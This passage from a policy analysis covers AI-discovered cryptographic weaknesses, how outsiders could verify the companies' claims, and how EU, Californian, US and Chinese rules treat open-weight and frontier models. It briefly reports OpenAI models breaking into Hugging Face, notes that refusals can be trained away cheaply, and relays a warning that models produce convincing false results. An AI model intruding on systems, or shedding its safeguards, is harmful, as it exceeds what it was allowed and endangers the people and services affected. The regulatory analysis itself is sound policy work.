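The value of q is unknown, but it probably rises as models improve. Bans like Anthropic's could lower it for groups that depend on US companies' models. Groups with similar models would tend to succeed or fail together, so the method could stay secret longer than the formula predicts.

The two periods in the table match actual deadlines. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish migrating by mid-2027, while the UK wants its highest-priority systems to migrate by the end of 2030 and has not changed that date. The US government has until 2030 to change how its most important systems exchange keys and until 2031 to replace their signatures, and agencies have until 2035 to finish. Secrecy might well protect the two companies until they have migrated, but relying on it until the government deadlines would be risky.

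Open-weight models could shorten the time further. AISI estimated that they trailed closed models by 4 to 7 months in cyberattacks. If the same lag applied to cryptography, and closed models could make these discoveries by October 2026, open-weight models would follow between February and May 2027. Nobody has published a measurement of the lag in cryptography, and it could be much longer for difficult mathematics. Researchers could measure it with CryptanalysisBench, a public benchmark that Anthropic helped build.

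If someone else rediscovered a withheld method, the public might not find out. An academic would probably tell someone, but an intelligence service would have strong reason to use the method secretly.

### What can outsiders check?

Reviery's *What OpenAI and Anthropic’s cryptography statement says, and doesn’t* (2026) argues that the joint statement "answers who and says almost nothing about what". Most of the statement's claims are hard to test without knowing which algorithm they concern.

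| Claim by Anthropic and OpenAI | What outsiders have to go on |
|---|---|
| Cryptography in use has weaknesses | confirmation by US agencies and the NCSC, without technical evidence |
| The companies found them separately | the companies' word, without dates |
| The weaknesses have always existed | true of any weakness in the mathematics |
| Post-quantum standards are unaffected | the companies' word, and a NIST statement that may concern other research |
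| There is no immediate threat to the public | similar assurances from US and UK officials |
| The companies will migrate by mid-2027 | the encryption their public servers use, but not their internal systems |

The official confirmations are less independent than they look. The NCSC learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels, and Whitehouse did not say whether British experts had checked it themselves. As Soghoian notes, NIST's statement of confidence refers to research that Anthropic had reported, which appears to be the published lattice work. The companies' decision to bring their own migration forward by several years is better evidence that they take the findings seriously, because migrating early is expensive.

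Outsiders could check the HAWK attack, however, by running the published code on the weakened version and seeing whether it recovered the key. The improved attack on AES, which Anthropic published at the same time, was much harder to check. It covers only seven of the cipher's ten rounds and needs far too much data for anyone to carry out. Claude found it in about a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to gain confidence in it. Green warns that models are even better at producing misleading results that look real than at producing real ones. The companies have not said whether the December attacks can be run, which matters a great deal.

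If they can, the companies could prove it without publishing the method. A cryptographer could generate a new key and ask them to recover it, and a correct answer would be convincing. The test would reveal which algorithm was affected, and it would not work for an attack that needs too much computation to run. Anthropic could also have published a hash of a dated report, as it does for software flaws, so readers could later confirm when it had the result. The joint statement contains no such hash.

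A panel of outside cryptographers could check the more theoretical claims privately and publish its opinion of how serious they are. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, which saw the lattice research before publication, might be able to do this. Soghoian understands that the people who know about the December findings are sworn to secrecy and risk losing access to more information if they speak. Other cryptographers can try to find the weaknesses themselves, but Anthropic's ban now prevents them from using Claude to do so.

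## How laws in the EU, the United States and China draw the line

Anthropic's ban on codebreaking research was the company's own decision, and companies and scientists made most of the earlier decisions to withhold something too. Laws also have to work for developers who would decide differently. They need a test for which models deserve special assessment, ideally one that a developer can apply before anybody knows what the model can do. The main rules at the end of 2026 use quite different tests:

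| Rule | What brings a model under it | Treatment of open release | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | training above 10²⁵ operations, or a Commission decision | less paperwork below the threshold, full duties above it | enforceable since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | training above 10²⁶ operations | same duties as for closed models | took effect in January 2026 |
| White House accord | its developer signed | some signatories publish weights | voluntary, first deadline 31 December 2026 |
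| US export controls | a transfer to a foreign person | published technology is generally outside them | used against two closed models in June 2026 |
| China's draft export list | the technology is on the list | near-automatic licence, and no control once public | consultation closed, interim registration in force |

### The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which means models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. Because capabilities are hard to measure in advance, the Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. A common estimate for language models is

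**training operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × tokens of training text.**

A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token and trains on 20 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the threshold. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. If this model used 40 billion per token, the same training would take 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations, which is under the threshold.

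According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, and the Commission accepts or rejects the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic-risk model. Providers of systemic-risk models must reduce the risks, report serious incidents, protect the models from theft and test them, including with adversarial methods.

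The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

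Some politicians want the AI Office to be more active. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face (quoted in the Chinese business outlet Yicai; Gao, 2026).

### The open-source exemption

Providers of free and open-source models do not have to keep technical documentation for the authorities, supply it to companies that build on the model, or appoint a representative in the EU. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. To qualify for these exemptions, they must publish the weights and let people use, modify and redistribute the model without charge. The law firm BCLP notes in *Racing Towards the August 2025 EU AI Act Compliance Deadline* that a licence limited to research or non-commercial use does not qualify.

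The exemption reduces paperwork for open models that the Act presumes to be less dangerous. It does not cover the most capable models, those with systemic risk, whose providers have every duty whether the weights are open or closed.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, published three days after the duties began, was probably below the threshold. If so, EU law did not require the worst-case tests that OpenAI ran. Training the model took 2.1 million H100 chip-hours. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision commonly used for training, so the chips would have performed about 7.6 × 10²⁴ operations at full speed, or about 3 × 10²⁴ at a more realistic 40% of that speed. Other work on the model could add to this total, because the Act counts computation cumulatively.

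Under EU rules, people who modify a model take on a provider's duties only if they use more than a third of the computation that went into the original. For gpt-oss, that threshold would be 700,000 chip-hours, or about $2.1 million at $3 an hour. Training away a model's refusals takes far less computation. The rule therefore exempts the modifications that matter most for misuse, along with thousands of harmless ones. This may make little difference, since someone preparing a model for crime would be unlikely to notify the Commission anyway.

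### Models "similarly safe" to existing ones

Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code. Its safety chapter, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), calls for independent outside evaluators. A provider can skip this evaluation if it cannot find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts, or if its model is "similarly safe" to one that has already been shown to comply. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists the access evaluators should get, which can include the model's internal activity and versions with the fewest safeguards.

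*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by Far.ai, gives the example of a developer that trains large, medium and small models together. If the developer shows that the largest is safe and protects the other two in a similar way, it has little more to do for those two. This avoids repeating the same tests, but it can also reduce what the public learns. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, models like the smaller two are exempt from the duty to publish summaries of safety reports.

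The provider compares the two models' benchmark scores and characteristics such as their architecture. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia article, notes that a company usually has this information only about its own models. The clause is much stricter than company policies that allow weaker safeguards when a rival's are weak, because the reference model must itself have passed. Developers could still gradually raise the baseline by using each slightly more capable model as the reference for the next, so the reference should always be a model that evaluators assessed in full.

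Equal benchmark scores are not enough to show that two models pose the same misuse risk when only one of them is open. The Code's drafters recognised that the provider of an open model cannot monitor its users. Özcan and colleagues report that the Code instead encourages open developers to concentrate on pre-release safeguards, documentation and warnings to people who build on their models.

### How a fixed threshold ages

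Suppose a capability takes 10²⁵ operations today, and better training methods divide the computation needed by three every year. After three years it takes 10²⁵ ÷ 3³, or about 3.7 × 10²³ operations, which is a 27th of the threshold.

Threefold a year is close to a widely used estimate. Epoch AI calculated in 2024 that the computation language models need to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. In the more recent contest to train the smallest version of GPT-2, the record time fell about 6.6-fold a year, which suggests a faster rate. But some of that speedup came from using the chips more efficiently, which does not reduce the number of operations.

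| Assumed rate | Fall per year | Operations needed after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Halving every 14 months | 1.8-fold | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Halving every 8 months | 2.8-fold | 4.4 × 10²³ |
| The example above | 3-fold | 3.7 × 10²³ |
| Halving every 5 months | 5.3-fold | 6.8 × 10²² |
| GPT-2 contest | 6.6-fold | 3.5 × 10²² |

Even at the slowest rate, a developer could reach the capability in three years with a sixth of the computation that triggers the presumption.

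The Commission must adjust the threshold as technology develops. More efficient training is a reason to lower it, but bigger budgets are a reason to raise it, because a run of 10²⁵ operations no longer produces one of the most advanced models. The Act defines systemic risk by reference to the most advanced models, so raising the threshold fits the text better. If the threshold rises, however, a capability that justified special assessment in one year could go without it a few years later, even though it is no less dangerous.

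Lowering the threshold to 3.7 × 10²³ operations would cover the capability in the example, but also a great many harmless models. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose from 10²³ operations, so there would be little difference between an ordinary general-purpose model and one with systemic risk. Designating individual models avoids this problem, provided the Commission learns about a dangerous ability in time, which for an open-weight model means before publication.

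### California's SB 53 and the White House accord

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. This threshold is ten times the EU's. If the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a capability that now needs 10²⁶ operations will need less than 10²⁵ after about two years. From 2027, a state agency must review the law's definitions every year and recommend changes.

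Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, when they release a new model, a summary of their risk assessments and the role of any outside evaluators. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Fines can reach $1 million per violation. The law has no exemption for open-weight models. It mainly gives outsiders more information to check, and it does not require a developer to withhold a model that scores badly.

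SB 53 also contains a baseline. It defines a catastrophic risk as, roughly, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The definition excludes information that people can find in a similar form from a source other than an AI model of this kind. A developer can therefore cite textbooks and websites but not a rival's chatbot, so the baseline does not rise each time someone releases another model.

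The United States has no comparable federal law, and in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The White House relies instead on an agreement with companies, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which they signed on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX would carry out the accord by setting up internal safety teams and hiring outside auditors by 31 December. As part of the same effort, the government is to produce minimum standards for internal controls a month later.

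An accord between companies and the president can change much faster than a statute, and it does not depend on a computing threshold that will become outdated. But it is voluntary, and none of those six companies made the Chinese open-weight models that came closest to the frontier in AISI's tests.

### Export controls once weights are public

US export law regulates the transfer of technology to foreigners, including those inside the United States. It generally does not cover published information. In January 2025 the Biden administration placed export controls on the weights of some advanced closed models for the first time, but excluded published weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on LessWrong, criticises this exclusion because it left most open development outside the rules. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

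The exclusion makes practical sense because a licence requirement can stop a company from sending a file to a foreign customer, but is useless when that customer can download it. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) concludes that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. The order that shut down Fable 5 in June 2026 was possible because Anthropic still controlled access to the model, and even then lawyers questioned whether using a hosted model is an export.

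A government could instead require a licence for the first publication of a model. According to an article in Just Security, developers would then have to check the identity of everyone who wanted the weights, which would end open access, and the controls would do little to prevent domestic misuse. Another article there predicts that if the United States stopped publishing models, universities, start-ups and governments that cannot afford to train their own would build on Chinese ones. This argument has become stronger as models like GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro have approached the capabilities of the best closed models.

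These objections are to banning publication, and they are weaker against a requirement to test a model first. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls a ban on open models "a terrible idea" but argues that their developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks like everyone else. Required testing costs money and may delay a release, but anyone can still download the model afterwards.

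### China's draft export list

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of controlled exports. Of these, 23 are in AI, covering large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing (Ministry of Commerce, 2026). Some exports would be prohibited, and others would need a licence. Xie and Huang (2026) report for the state news agency Xinhua that the draft prohibits exporting technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and restricts exporting technology that uses AI to search for software flaws.

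These two entries define technology by what it does, so a model trained more efficiently is still covered, whereas it could fall below a computing threshold. But many general-purpose models can both find flaws and write malicious code, so much will depend on how officials classify a model when the prohibited task is one of its hundreds of abilities. In an interview published by the state broadcaster's CCTV News (2026), the ministry's spokesperson said that most entries had specific technical criteria and that officials would remove technologies that were no longer advanced.

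The draft does not cover technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers. This exemption reflects the fact that nobody can recall a published model, but it also means that once one company publishes a technology, the rules no longer cover it for anyone else. Companies that want to publish something new would get a nearly automatic licence and could publish almost as soon as they applied. The government would therefore get notice of an open release but have little chance to stop it.

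AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would also exempt foreigners' use of Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. They would cover installing a restricted model on a foreign customer's own machines. The US order of June did almost the reverse, since it cut off foreigners' access to models that never left Anthropic's servers. A foreign criminal could therefore still use a hosted Chinese model or download a published one, and the draft would mainly affect business deals between identifiable companies. The draft is thus better suited to keeping technology from competitors than to preventing misuse, which the ministry gives as one of its reasons.

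The consultation closed on 15 November. Until a final list takes effect, exporters must register each transfer and state the parties, destination, technology, intended use and expected price. Registration is not a safety assessment. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports, citing an account linked to state media, that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered open releases by 22 October. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro the next day.

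Chinese domestic law adds little on dangerous capabilities. Özcan and colleagues write that the 2023 rules for generative AI services cover both open and closed models but focus on content, intellectual property and users' rights. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* reports that a newer statutory article calls for risk prevention but sets no detailed duties, and that lawmakers have planned a general AI law but have not published an official draft. Tse and colleagues note that nobody has yet set risk thresholds specifically for open-weight models.

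### Controls outside the model

All of these rules depend on developers obeying them, and none can remove a copy of a model from a criminal's computer. Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can freely publish a model of a kind that another considers too dangerous to release. Licence terms are a weak substitute for law. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but people allegedly used its models for Chinese military purposes.

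This objection is strongest when a capability has already spread. In the hypothetical example with $250 million of expected harm a year, blocking one more release prevents only $5 million, while a defence that stops a tenth of otherwise successful attacks prevents $25 million, whichever model the attackers use. But if only 500 people have the capability and a release would give it to five million, withholding that release prevents nearly all of the $250 million. Few organisations can train such a model, and every later copy comes from one of them, so a duty on those organisations can be worthwhile even though criminals ignore it.

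**Hosting platforms** are an obvious place to act because most people download weights from a few sites. A site can delete a version retrained for fraud or abuse imagery while leaving the original available to honest users. It cannot examine every model, since Hugging Face alone had more than 200,000 text-generation models in July 2025, according to Özcan and colleagues. People can also share the files directly. The weights of Meta's first Llama model spread through BitTorrent in March 2023, when Meta was giving them only to approved researchers.

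**Cloud providers** matter because the largest open models are hard to run at home. Tse and colleagues think this concentrates misuse of these models among well-resourced actors. At two bytes per parameter, GLM-5.2's weights fill the memory of 19 H100 chips, and someone who rents that many leaves a payment record. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which opposes export controls on models, argues that the firms providing access are often best placed to act. But the weights fit on five chips when compressed to half a byte per parameter, with some loss of quality. Customers may also move to a provider in another country, and closer monitoring would expose the private work of everyone who stayed.

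DNA synthesis companies can stop an order whether the customer got the design from an open model, a closed one or a textbook. Screening puts very little burden on most biologists, and it works at a step that no chatbot can do for an attacker. But attackers will look for a manufacturer that doesn't screen, so the benefit depends on how many companies take part. Screening software also needs regular updates, as Wittmann and colleagues showed with their redesigned proteins.

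**Software patching** protects against human attackers as well as every model, and nobody has to decide who is malicious. But it is slow, as Project Glasswing showed, and the extra work often falls to volunteers, whereas the company that releases a model pays for any testing the law requires.

Some harms have no later step of this kind. Someone who makes a fake nude of a classmate needs neither a laboratory nor a software vulnerability, so governments rely on laws against making and sharing such images.
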